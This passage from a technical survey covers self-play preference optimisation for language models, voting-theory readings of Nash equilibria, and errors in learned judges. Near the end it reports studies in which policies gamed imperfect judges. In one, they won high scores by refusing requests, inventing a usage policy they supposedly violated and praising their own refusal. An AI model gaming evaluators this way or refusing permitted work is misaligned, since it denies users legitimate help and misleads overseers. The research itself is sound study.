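This cycle can arise only if at least some judges are individually inconsistent, as a person or a trained network can be. People who each rank the options consistently can still produce a cycle when their choices are pooled, a result long known in voting theory, but not one this strong. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three results "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the pooled percentages can add up to at most 200, and here they add up to 210. When no cycle exists and one response beats every other, the equilibrium is to give that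 response every time.

### One policy plays both sides

For three responses, a little algebra finds the equilibrium. A language model has to learn it, and since the game is symmetric, one copy is enough. Swamy and colleagues built an algorithm called SPO on this fact. In each round it draws several responses from the current policy, asks the judge to compare them with one another, and gives each response its win rate as a reward. For single responses to a prompt, the idealised update is

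new π(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π))

where P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π. This is the multiplicative weights rule again, with the win rate as the payoff. RLHF usually trains against a fixed score, whereas here the reward moves with the policy. In the cycle above, C earns a good reward while the policy mostly answers A, and a poor one once the policy has switched to B.

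SPO inherits the single-learner guarantee for the average policy, which assumes that

- the two preference probabilities for any pair add up to 1, and the judge stays the same throughout;
- the set of available policies is convex and compact, which means, among other things, that any mixture of two policies is itself available;
- the learner is no-regret, and in the basic version it sees the exact payoff of every choice, including those it did not try.

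An appendix relaxes the last assumption to cover learners that see only the comparisons they asked for. Swamy and colleagues also prove that self-play converges faster when there is no cycle and one option clearly beats all the others. The average policy's distance from equilibrium then shrinks roughly like 1/T instead of 1/√T, though the bound grows with the number of options.

SPO was tested on small choice problems and simulated robots. With three options and a judge that pooled three groups of people, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while training on a fitted reward model typically ended with a single option. In another test, the judge compared a four-legged robot's final positions, and the judge's preferences ran in a circle around the starting point. The robot's position swept out full circles during training. On average it matched the expected minimax winner, which spreads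 evenly over all directions, but at any moment the policy favoured one direction. The practical algorithm returns whichever policy did best on validation data, not the average policy that the theorem describes.

When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the judge's verdicts at random, SPO did noticeably worse than training with a reward model in some environments, because fitting a reward model averages out part of the noise.

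### SPPO turns the update into a regression

The update has a practical problem for language models: rescaling the probabilities requires a sum over all possible texts. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, avoid the sum with a method known as SPPO. They start by taking logarithms:

log(new π(y) / π(y)) = η P(y ≻ π) − log Z

Z is the number that does the rescaling. The right-hand side is now a target, and a network can learn to match it by least squares on sampled responses. Wu and colleagues estimate the win rate by comparing each response with a few others from the same policy, and replace log Z with η/2. The network then minimises the average of

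[log(new π(y) / π(y)) − η(estimated win rate − 1/2)]²

A response's probability should rise if it wins more than half the time, fall if it wins less, and stay the same if it wins exactly half. In the earlier three-response cycle, with η = 1 and a current policy that chooses each response a third of the time, the targets are −0.033 for A and B and 0.067 for C. C therefore becomes about 7 per cent more likely in this round.

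Replacing log Z with η/2 works well for small steps, because a policy wins half the time against itself. In the example, the exact value of log Z is 0.501. Other methods, such as Direct Nash Optimization, remove Z by subtracting one response's equation from another's. Wu and colleagues object that a network can satisfy the resulting loss by making the worse response much less likely without making the better one more likely.

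Their theorem states that the average policy over T rounds approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. It has four assumptions:

- the judge is a fixed function whose two probabilities for a pair add up to 1;
- the network can represent every exact update, and training finds it;
- win rates and Z are exact, not estimates from a handful of samples;
- the step size η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

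The experiments departed from nearly all of this. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the judge, PairRM, a network with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. Training used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each and evaluated the policy from each round, not an average over rounds.

They also set η to 1,000, so the exact update would multiply the odds between two responses by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, if their win rates differed by one percentage point. This is close to switching to the best response every round, which leads to cycling in rock-paper-scissors. At this η, the inequality in the proof can't guarantee the average policy a win rate above 0.05 per cent against its strongest opponent. η/2 is also a poor approximation of log Z at this size. Wu and colleagues calculate in an appendix that log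 Z is close to η itself if the judge has a strict ranking of the responses. The training probably worked because small gradient steps moved the network only a fraction of the way to its targets, in which case the theorem explains little of its success.

The results were good for early 2024. On a benchmark that corrects for length, the share of responses that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to its own rose from 17 to 29 per cent for one small model, and from 23 to 39 per cent for another. A comparison with PairRM itself as the judge is more informative about the guarantee. SPPO's third-round policy did worse in it than the third-round policy of a rival method, IPO, whereas an equilibrium policy would not lose to any other policy under its own judge. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long responses. They may well be right, and that is a good reason not to prefer IPO's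 model. But in their game, exploiting this bias is a legitimate way to win, and SPPO's policy was vulnerable to it.

Later work has proposed fixes. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts the win-rate margins for how similar in meaning the two responses are. *RSPO* (2025) addresses a different weakness by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. Each round of SPPO keeps the policy near the previous round's policy but doesn't limit its distance from the original model, so over many rounds the policy can drift to responses on which the judge is unreliable.

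### Nash-MD and the penalty that makes the last policy converge

Munos and colleagues had built such a penalty into their version of the game from the start. Each policy pays for its distance from a reference model μ, and the opponent's payment counts in its favour:

regularised payoff to π = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty. As with DeepNash's penalty in Stratego, the game stays constant-sum, and its value is still 1/2.

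The penalty also leaves only one equilibrium. Without it there can be many: if the judge can't tell two responses apart, for instance, an equilibrium policy can divide its probability between them in any way. With it, the payoff curves downwards in a player's own policy, and the proof uses this curvature to rule out a second equilibrium. The one that remains satisfies

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π*) / τ)

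This has the same form as the solution of ordinary RLHF, except that the score is now the win rate against the policy itself. In the three-response cycle, with a reference model that gives each response a third of the time and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities move from 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33 to about 0.20, 0.37 and 0.44. The regularised equilibrium is slightly exploitable in the original game, where the best opponent wins 52.2 per cent of comparisons against it. A weaker penalty makes it less exploitable, and halving τ lowers the best opponent's win rate to 50.8 per cent.

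A penalty can also make the game and the score favor different policies even when the preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with a poor, a middling and a good response, in which a Bradley-Terry score fits the judge's preferences perfectly. Suppose the policy must give the poor response twice as often as the good one, a ratio that a strong penalty can more or less force. The policy then gets the highest average score by giving the poor response two thirds of the time and the good one a third. But the judge prefers the middling response to that mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons, because a response that wins by a wide margin raises the average score but still counts as only one win.

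To find the regularised equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes multiplicative weights. Each round has two steps. The algorithm first builds an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference model:

opponent(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ)

It then makes a multiplicative weights update that starts from this opponent and rewards responses for beating it:

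new π(y) ∝ opponent(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ opponent))

The blending pulls the policy towards the reference model at every update, which damps the circling. In the cycle, five updates with τ = 0.1 and the theorem's step sizes take the policy from probabilities of one third each to 0.16, 0.32 and 0.51, close to the 0.20, 0.37 and 0.44 it converges to. Plain multiplicative weights would move further from the unregularised equilibrium with every update, as it did in rock-paper-scissors.

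The theorem covers the last policy, so there are no old versions to store. With η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t, the policy after T rounds satisfies

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

Munos and colleagues compare Nash-MD with ordinary mirror descent, in which the policy plays its current self instead of the blend. The last policy also converges under mirror descent, but how fast depends on the smallest probability the reference model gives to any response. That probability is extremely small for long texts, and the bound for Nash-MD doesn't contain it.

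The bound contains τ², so a weaker penalty requires many more rounds for the same guarantee. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 takes 80,000 rounds with τ = 0.1 and eight million with τ = 0.01. The bound is very loose in the small example, where the divergence falls to about 0.012 after five rounds.

The theorem for Nash-MD assumes

- a fixed judge whose two probabilities for a pair add up to 1;
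- a penalty with τ above zero, so the destination is the equilibrium of the regularised game;
- a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for every response and can change each one freely;
- the exact win rate of every response against the blended opponent;
- step sizes that follow the schedule above.

A neural network easily meets the penalty condition but barely meets the last three. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computing the blend for whole responses is infeasible, so Munos and colleagues blend the two models' probabilities for each next token instead. This gives a different opponent, and they leave the size of the difference to future work. They also keep the reference model's share of the blend constant, while in the theorem it shrinks towards zero.

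Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarizing online posts and used PaLM 2, a large language model, to compare the summaries. A policy trained against a blend of itself and the reference model, with a one-eighth share for the reference model, beat one trained by pure self-play in 59 per cent of comparisons and one trained only against the reference model in 84 per cent. It also beat an RLHF baseline in 60 per cent, but Munos and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this because the two approaches relied on different learned judges. Pure self-play did about as well as RLHF. The results suggest that the choice of opponent matters, but they don't measure how far any of these policies is from equilibrium.

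Researchers have since proposed many variants, with faster convergence or more than two players. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that most of the analyses still treat the preference game as fixed and known. Under that assumption, the only question is how many rounds of computation it takes to reach the equilibrium. In practice, collecting each comparison takes resources, and the learner's current policy determines which comparisons it collects.

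### SPIN plays itself but imitates demonstrations

One well-known method has "self-play" in its name but doesn't solve a preference game. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which needs no judge. It starts from a model that has already trained on a set of prompts with good responses, the demonstrations. In each round, the current model writes its own responses to the same prompts. The new model then learns to tell the demonstrations from these responses, by minimising the average of

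log(1 + exp(−λ × [log(new p(y) / old p(y)) − log(new p(y′) / old p(y′))]))

Here y is a demonstration, y′ is the old model's response to the same prompt, and λ controls how far the model moves per round. The loss falls when the new model makes the demonstration more likely and the old model's response less likely. The new model then becomes the opponent in the next round.

The opponent really is an earlier copy, as in other forms of self-play. But the demonstrations always win, however good the copy's response is. If training finds the best solution in every round, the update is

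new p(y) ∝ old p(y) × (demonstration probability of y / old p(y))^(1/λ)

For example, suppose a response makes up 40 per cent of the demonstrations for a prompt, and the model gives it 10 per cent of the time. With λ = 2, the response's probability doubles before rescaling. With λ = 1, the model would match the demonstrations after one round, and further rounds would not change it.

Chen and colleagues prove that a model that matches the demonstrations cannot improve further on the training objective, and that any other model can if λ is chosen suitably. They assume that some setting of the network reproduces the demonstrations' probabilities exactly and that the loss function is convex and decreasing. Their proof does not establish that gradient training of a real network reaches this stopping point.

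SPIN's stopping point is not a minimax winner. A judge might prefer a response that is not in the demonstrations, and SPIN would never search for it. If the demonstrations consisted of A, B and C in equal parts, SPIN would settle on producing each a third of the time, and C beats that mixture 56.7 per cent of the time. In the experiments, the average score on six standard tests rose from 58 to 63, with gains shrinking each round until they almost vanished. OpenAI's models wrote the demonstrations, although the paper describes the target as human data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how well the model can perform.

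## Is an equilibrium of preferences what people want?

Training a Go program to be unbeatable needs no justification, because the point of Go is to win. Since a language model has no match to win, someone has to argue that the equilibrium of the preference game is worth having. It guarantees only that the judge won't prefer any other policy's answers to the model's more than half the time. The usual argument is that a single score can't represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. That argument matters in practice only if such cycles occur.

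### Language model judges contradict themselves

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for circles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They took three models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a standard instruction set for comparing models, and had a judge compare every pair in both orders, twice per order. GPT-4-Turbo's averaged verdicts formed a circle on 4 per cent of the instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8 per cent when they were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced circles on 21 to 23 per cent, whichever models it compared. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce circles 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circles. The weaker judge's circles therefore look more like an inability to tell the answers apart than a preference.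 Xu and colleagues suspect the same, and find that favouring answers because of their position accounts for part of the effect in both judges.

After averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, no preference cycles remained among 20 models. This is somewhat reassuring for ranking models but less so for training them, because the preference game is separate for each prompt.

Other measurements vary widely, partly because they count different things. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of judgements on long answers, reports circles at rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. It treats some triples as untestable, such as those in which one answer beats both others, so its rates are not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68 per cent for Qwen2.5-Max.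 It counts the share of answers that belong to any group connected by a loop of verdicts, and records a tie whenever the judge changes its verdict after the answers swap places. If A beats B but both tie with C, all three count as non-transitive, although no circle of wins exists. The figure therefore measures how often the judge fails to give a clean ranking, which is a much broader problem than circles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises the literature as finding that circles are common, vary with the model and the task, and get worse with weaker judges.

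If circular preferences were only noise around one true ranking, more comparisons would average them out. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this explanation on seven open-weight models. The models compared pairs from four sets of 50 items: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings. If each item had one score and the noise were independent, a model that picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. All the models broke this rule significantly on every task they completed, even with the wording and order held fixed.

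A result of 65 per cent in the last comparison would break the rule without creating a circle, but some preferences did form circles. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues explain such patterns by treating one model as a mixture of several consistent rankings, like a population of voters. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, though for Gemma 4 31B it reduced to a single ranking on three of the four tasks.

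Two of these tasks have a right answer. If a judge ranks one city as larger than a second, the second as larger than a third, and the third as larger than the first, at least one of its comparisons is wrong, and the equilibrium will spread the model's answers over all three cities. A cycle in a judge's preferences is a reason to play the preference game only if it reflects something people want.

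### Circles among people are plausible but poorly measured

The Condorcet paradox is the simplest case in which people's preferences are individually consistent but form a cycle as a group. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if every division of the population among the six possible rankings is equally likely, about 6 per cent of divisions produce a cycle.

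With more answers, circles become much more likely. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more labellers and n answers, the probability of at least one circle is at least 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂. They prove this first for labellers who choose rankings completely at random (impartial culture), and then for the more realistic Luce model, in which each answer has a weight and a labeller builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next-best answer with probability proportional to its weight. They also prove that a score which puts every majority's favourite higher exists exactly when there is no circle, and conclude that scores almost always fail when there are many answers.

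The theorem is more relevant to panels of labellers than to the public. Under the Luce model, the chance that a random person ranks one answer above another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of both weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. In a very large population, the majority always favours the answer with the larger weight, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from a panel of fixed size, in which chance decides the many near-ties. A dataset with a handful of labellers could well contain many cycles even if the population has none.

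There is little direct evidence that people's preferences form circles. Liu and colleagues cite a documented case in real-world data, but it does not concern answers from language models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a preference model that can represent circles, but its "cyclic" dataset is artificial. It compares one pair of answers on honesty, for example, and the next on helpfulness, so that the verdicts form a circle. This tests whether a model can learn circles, but does not show that anyone's overall preferences contain them.

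### The equilibrium as a voting rule

There is a case for the game even when preferences don't form a circle. Suppose that 51 per cent of people prefer answer X to Y, 60 per cent prefer X to Z, and 70 per cent prefer Y to Z. There is no circle here, and X is a Condorcet winner, an answer that wins a majority against each of the others. But Y has the higher average win rate, because it beats Z by more, so RLHF will favour Y if the data include each pair equally often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that ranking answers by average win rate is the Borda rule, a voting method from the eighteenth century.

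The equilibrium of the preference game is also a voting rule, called maximal lotteries. In the example, it always chooses X. When preferences run in a circle, it chooses at random among the options. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) trained a language model on a population with circular preferences among three colours, and the model named each colour about a third of the time. The paper cites a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies Arrow's axioms. No ordinary rule for three or more options can satisfy them all. One of these axioms is that the choice between two options should not depend on how people feel about a third.

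People could dispute whether X is the better answer. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority prefers and others strongly oppose. Some people will see this as a strength, while others will think it leads to bland answers. The Borda rule is also sensitive to near-duplicates. If a model has produced twenty paraphrases of Z, Y gets twenty chances to win a comparison against essentially the same answer.

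Because X wins by only one percentage point, one might expect the equilibrium to be fragile. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that it tolerates large errors of one kind. They replace the true preference t in each comparison by some function Ψ(t), which can represent a deliberate change to the payoff or a badly calibrated preference model. The equilibrium still always selects the Condorcet winner if and only if

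Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

So if the preference model records the 51 per cent majority for X over Y as 90 per cent, an error of 39 points, the equilibrium does not change. But if the model is off by two points and records 49 per cent, Y beats both other answers and the equilibrium switches entirely from X to Y.

The proof needs only the comparisons that involve the Condorcet winner. A policy that always gives the winner never does worse than a tie. Any policy that sometimes gives something else does worse than a tie against an opponent that always gives the winner, so it can't be an equilibrium.

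Getting a close majority right takes a lot of data. To identify a 51 per cent majority correctly with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need nearly 6,800 independent votes on that pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that real datasets cover only a sparse set of pairs, so the preference model has to infer most majorities from similar cases. The theorem identifies which errors developers should worry about but doesn't reduce how often they occur.

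When there is no Condorcet winner, one can still ask that the model avoid answers that clearly lose. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group. If A, B and C beat one another in a circle and each of them also beats D, the Smith set is A, B and C. With the true preferences as payoffs, the equilibrium gives answers only from this set. Shi and colleagues show that among functions continuous at 1/2, this survives exactly when Ψ also satisfies

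Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2)

In every comparison, the recorded preferences for the two sides must add up to the same total, as the players' payoffs do in a symmetric zero-sum game.

If a preference model's shares for two responses don't sum to 100 per cent, the equilibrium can favour a response that a majority ranks below every other. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40, and all three beat D by 51 to 49. Suppose also that the model records the winners' shares correctly but the losers' shares too low, with 40 becoming 20 and 49 becoming 48. A player who always answers D then gets at least 48 per cent. One who mixes A, B and C equally gets only 43 per cent against an opponent who does the same, because the model greatly understates the losers' shares among those three. If the opponent tries to minimise the first player's recorded payoff, the first player's equilibrium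 policy is always to answer D. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use, including those of Munos and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, do not guarantee that the two shares sum to 100 per cent. Averaging the model's verdicts over both orders of the responses guarantees this.

### A KL penalty reverses the robustness

All the voting results so far assume no KL penalty. Shi and colleagues leave it out of their game, and Liu and colleagues let its weight go to zero. In practice, developers keep the penalty, and it changes which errors matter.

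Suppose a reference model gives two answers equally often, and a 51 per cent majority prefers the first. Without a penalty, the equilibrium always gives the first answer. With Munos and colleagues' penalty at a weight of τ = 0.1, the odds in favour of the first answer at the regularised equilibrium are exp(0.01/0.1), so it appears only 52.5 per cent of the time.

| Recorded majority for the first answer | No penalty | τ = 0.1 |
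|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0% | 47.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 98.2% |

The penalised policy changes little when the majority switches sides, but it changes a lot when the preference model overstates the margin. The preference model's calibration therefore matters again, even though the theorem makes it irrelevant. A regularised equilibrium is also not Condorcet-consistent, because the reference model's probabilities can outweigh a narrow majority.

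### How much average utility does the equilibrium lose?

Majorities are not the only standard. One could also ask how satisfied people are on average, which pairwise comparisons don't reveal directly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what gets lost. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and users may disagree completely. A user prefers answer x to answer y with probability

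1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. It is not the weight of the KL penalty, which is often also written β. With β = 4.6, a user picks the best possible answer over the worst possible one 99 per cent of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves, so the best possible distortion is 1.

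For the equilibrium policy, Gölz and colleagues prove a distortion of at most

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large. With β = 4.6 it is about 2.34, so the policy achieves at least 43 per cent of the best possible average.

The proof is short. The probability of a win is an S-shaped curve in the difference between two utilities, steepest in the middle, where its slope is β/4. If it were a straight line, the average win rate would give the difference in average utility exactly. Because it flattens out, Gölz and colleagues bound it from above by a linear expression:

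win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ β(L u(x) − ℓ u(y))

L is 1/4, and βℓ is the curve's average slope between a tie and the largest possible lead. Because the bound is linear, it still holds after averaging over users and answers. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero, and the equilibrium policy's average utility must be at least ℓ/L times the best. With β = 4.6, ℓ is about 0.107, and L/ℓ gives the 2.34.

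No method has a better worst-case guarantee if each user contributes only one comparison. Suppose 19 per cent of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 81 per cent give the special answer 0 and all the others 0.1. With β = 4.6, users as a group then split almost evenly between the two answers in every comparison. The comparisons can't reveal which answer is special, although its average utility is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.081. A method that has to guess among many answers will almost always miss it. The ratio of the two averages is about 2.3, and it rises to the bound as the majority's preference weakens.

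RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β and at most of order β². With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. The following case, with β = 4.6, has the same structure as Gölz and colleagues' proof.

| Answer | Utility to 96% of users | Utility to 4% of users | Average utility | Wins against c |
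|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c, and b therefore scores slightly higher than a. If the reference model almost never produces c, the KL limit keeps the policy from moving there, which leaves only a and b. RLHF ends up with b, which has a fifth of a's average utility. The Nash method compares a with b directly, and a wins 70 per cent of the time. If the pairs in the data are not independent draws, the loss under RLHF has no upper bound.

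These cases need data that differ greatly from what the reference model writes. When the comparisons come from the reference model itself, as they often do, Gölz and colleagues know of no exponential example and leave open whether one exists. The comparison between the methods is therefore less lopsided in practice than the worst cases suggest. But the guarantee for the Nash method, unlike the voting results, holds with a KL limit or a KL penalty. In that setting, the method achieves at least a share of the best average utility among policies that stay at least as close to the reference model.

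### What a majority leaves out

The theorem about recorded majorities also has a drawback. If recording 51 per cent as 90 per cent doesn't change the equilibrium, then the equilibrium doesn't distinguish a population that is almost evenly split from one that nearly agrees. Nor does it reflect whether the 49 per cent mildly prefer the other answer or badly need it.

One might want the model's answers to reflect the split, so that an answer 51 per cent of people prefer appears 51 per cent of the time. For preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the natural target makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff makes every such target the unique equilibrium if the payoff is a smooth function of the pairwise preference, with one fixed value for an answer against itself. A suitable payoff exists if it can depend on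 the number of possible answers, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

Their proof again leaves out the KL penalty, which can bring the shares of responses closer to the shares of people who prefer them. In the example with two answers and a penalty weight of 0.25, an answer preferred by 51 per cent of people makes up 51 per cent of responses, but one preferred by 90 per cent makes up only 83 per cent. RLHF, the simpler method, does better here if the Bradley-Terry model holds. It can then match the shares exactly when the reference probability is equal for every answer and the penalty weight is 1.

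Asking the model for several answers doesn't help if they are all the same. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) let a model draw k answers, and the user picks a favourite. If 51 per cent of users prefer one of two answers, the Nash policy gives that answer every time, and the other 49 per cent gain nothing from the extra draws. A policy that gave each answer half the time would include both in 75 per cent of sets of three. Cai and Zheng propose a game with k + 1 players, in which each player tries to beat all the others at once. Drawing k answers from its symmetric equilibrium wins at least k/(k + 1) of comparisons with any policy that gives one answer, or 75 per cent for three draws, and no method can guarantee more. With one draw, the game is the ordinary preference game and the guarantee is 50 per cent.

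A policy can also have high average utility while giving some users nothing. Suppose 80 per cent of users assign one answer a utility of 1 and another a utility of 0, and the other 20 per cent do the reverse. The Nash policy always gives the first answer, so average utility is 0.8, the highest that a single policy for everyone can achieve. Its distortion is therefore 1, the best possible value, even though 20 per cent of users get a utility of 0.

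*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses what a service knows about its users to fix this. Its method, GLHF, takes a list of possibly overlapping groups and learns a policy that depends on a user's memberships. Within each group, no fixed policy is substantially preferable to the learned one on average. As the number of comparisons grows, every listed group gets the factor of about β/2 that the Nash method guarantees only for the whole population, and a group whose members share a favourite answer does better still. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 under GLHF, compared with 1.28 under the Nash method. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the answers a language model can write, and the method protects only the groups that the developer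 lists.

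## What happens when the payoff comes from a fallible judge?

People cannot compare every pair of answers that comes up in training, so the judge is usually a neural network, which makes mistakes. Self-play then moves toward an equilibrium of the judge's preferences. How well that equilibrium serves people depends on the size of the judge's errors and which answers they favour.

### If every error is small, the loss is small

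P(y ≻ y′) is the true probability that people prefer response y to y′, and Q(y ≻ y′) is the judge's estimate. We assume that Q(y ≻ y′) + Q(y′ ≻ y) = 1 and that Q is off by at most ε for every pair. Averaging over responses can't increase the error, so Q(π ≻ π′) and P(π ≻ π′) also differ by at most ε for any two policies π and π′.

Let π̂ be an equilibrium policy of the judge's game. According to the judge, it wins at least half the time against every opponent π′, so its true win rate satisfies

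P(π̂ ≻ π′) ≥ Q(π̂ ≻ π′) − ε ≥ 1/2 − ε

If the judge's win rates are off by at most three percentage points on every pair, no opponent can truly win more than 53 per cent of comparisons against the equilibrium policy. Training may also stop short of the equilibrium. If the best opponent then wins 1/2 + δ of comparisons according to the judge, it truly wins at most 1/2 + δ + ε, where ε is the judge's maximum error. As in the bound for the poker program DeepStack, more computation reduces δ but not ε.

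In general games the loss can be twice as large. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) proves a bound of 2ε, because the estimate of a player's equilibrium payoff may be ε too high and the estimate of the payoff from switching may be ε too low. The preference game avoids the first error because its value is 1/2 under any judge.

The remaining ε is unavoidable. Suppose 45 per cent of people prefer X to Y, but the judge records 50.1 per cent. The equilibrium of the judge's game always gives X, so an opponent who always gives Y wins 55 per cent of the time. The judge's error of 5.1 points has lowered the win rate that the equilibrium guarantees by 5 points, from 50 per cent to 45.

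### A tiny average error can hide a huge one

The argument requires a limit on the error for every pair, which enough data can provide when there are few options. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) bounds the error of an equilibrium computed from a table of estimated preferences. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) makes a similar argument for learned rewards, with an error that shrinks like 1/√N after N comparisons.

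Such a table is impractical for text. A thousand possible responses to one prompt form 499,500 pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 3,400 independent votes on each pair would put all the estimates within five percentage points of the true values with 95 per cent confidence, which comes to about 1.7 billion votes for one prompt. A preference model therefore has to generalise from a few comparisons, and developers can check only its average error on data similar to its training data.

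Suppose that a reference model gives a certain bad response once in a thousand times, and that its other responses are all equally good. People prefer any of the others to the bad one 95 per cent of the time, but the judge prefers the bad one 95 per cent of the time. On all other pairs the judge is exactly right. If developers draw test pairs from the reference model, about one pair in 500 contains the bad response, and the judge's average error is 0.18 percentage points. But in the judge's game the bad response beats every other response, so the equilibrium policy always gives it, and people would prefer almost any opponent's response 95 per cent of the time.

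The proof depends on the judge's error on pairs of responses that the trained policy and its opponent produce. Training changes which pairs they produce and favours responses that the judge overrates.

A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to whether policies will learn to exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained policies against judges that compare an answer to a maths problem with the known solution. In all three runs on hard problems, policies learned to exploit a judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy, but they exploited a judge with 93.3 per cent accuracy in only one of three runs. A better predictor was how often the starting policy gave a given kind of bad answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate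 alone identified that flaw in only 6. The original policy gave these bad answers too rarely for exploitation to start within 300 steps, so Lyu and colleagues had planted them in the policy's earlier training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied open-ended requests, which have no known solution. They treated the verdicts of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth and trained smaller judges to imitate them. Some of these judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, and others gave it immediately. Training greatly narrowed the gap in how well the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b. But as policies trained against the immediate judges earned higher and higher scores from them, their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. This is over-optimisation, which means continuing to optimise an imperfect measure after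 it has stopped tracking the goal.

Policies trained against the reasoning judges also scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, the model used as ground truth, by refusing the request, making up a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the outside judge on a public benchmark, where a small Llama model using it won about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning judges had passed on the weaknesses of gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4.1 shared them.

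### Random mistakes slow learning and systematic ones redirect it

Not every error hurts the equilibrium. Suppose the judge gets the right verdict but then flips it at random in a share ρ of comparisons. A true preference t becomes

(1 − ρ)t + ρ(1 − t) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ρ)(t − 1/2)

Flipping 30 per cent of verdicts at random shrinks every lead by the same factor, so a 70 per cent majority looks like 58 per cent. The equilibrium does not change, so the loss is zero, although the general bound allows a loss of up to 30 points. Detecting a given lead does take about six times as many comparisons. With a KL penalty, the equilibrium moves, because shrinking the leads has the same effect as strengthening the penalty. At this noise level, a penalty of τ = 0.1 acts like one of 0.25.

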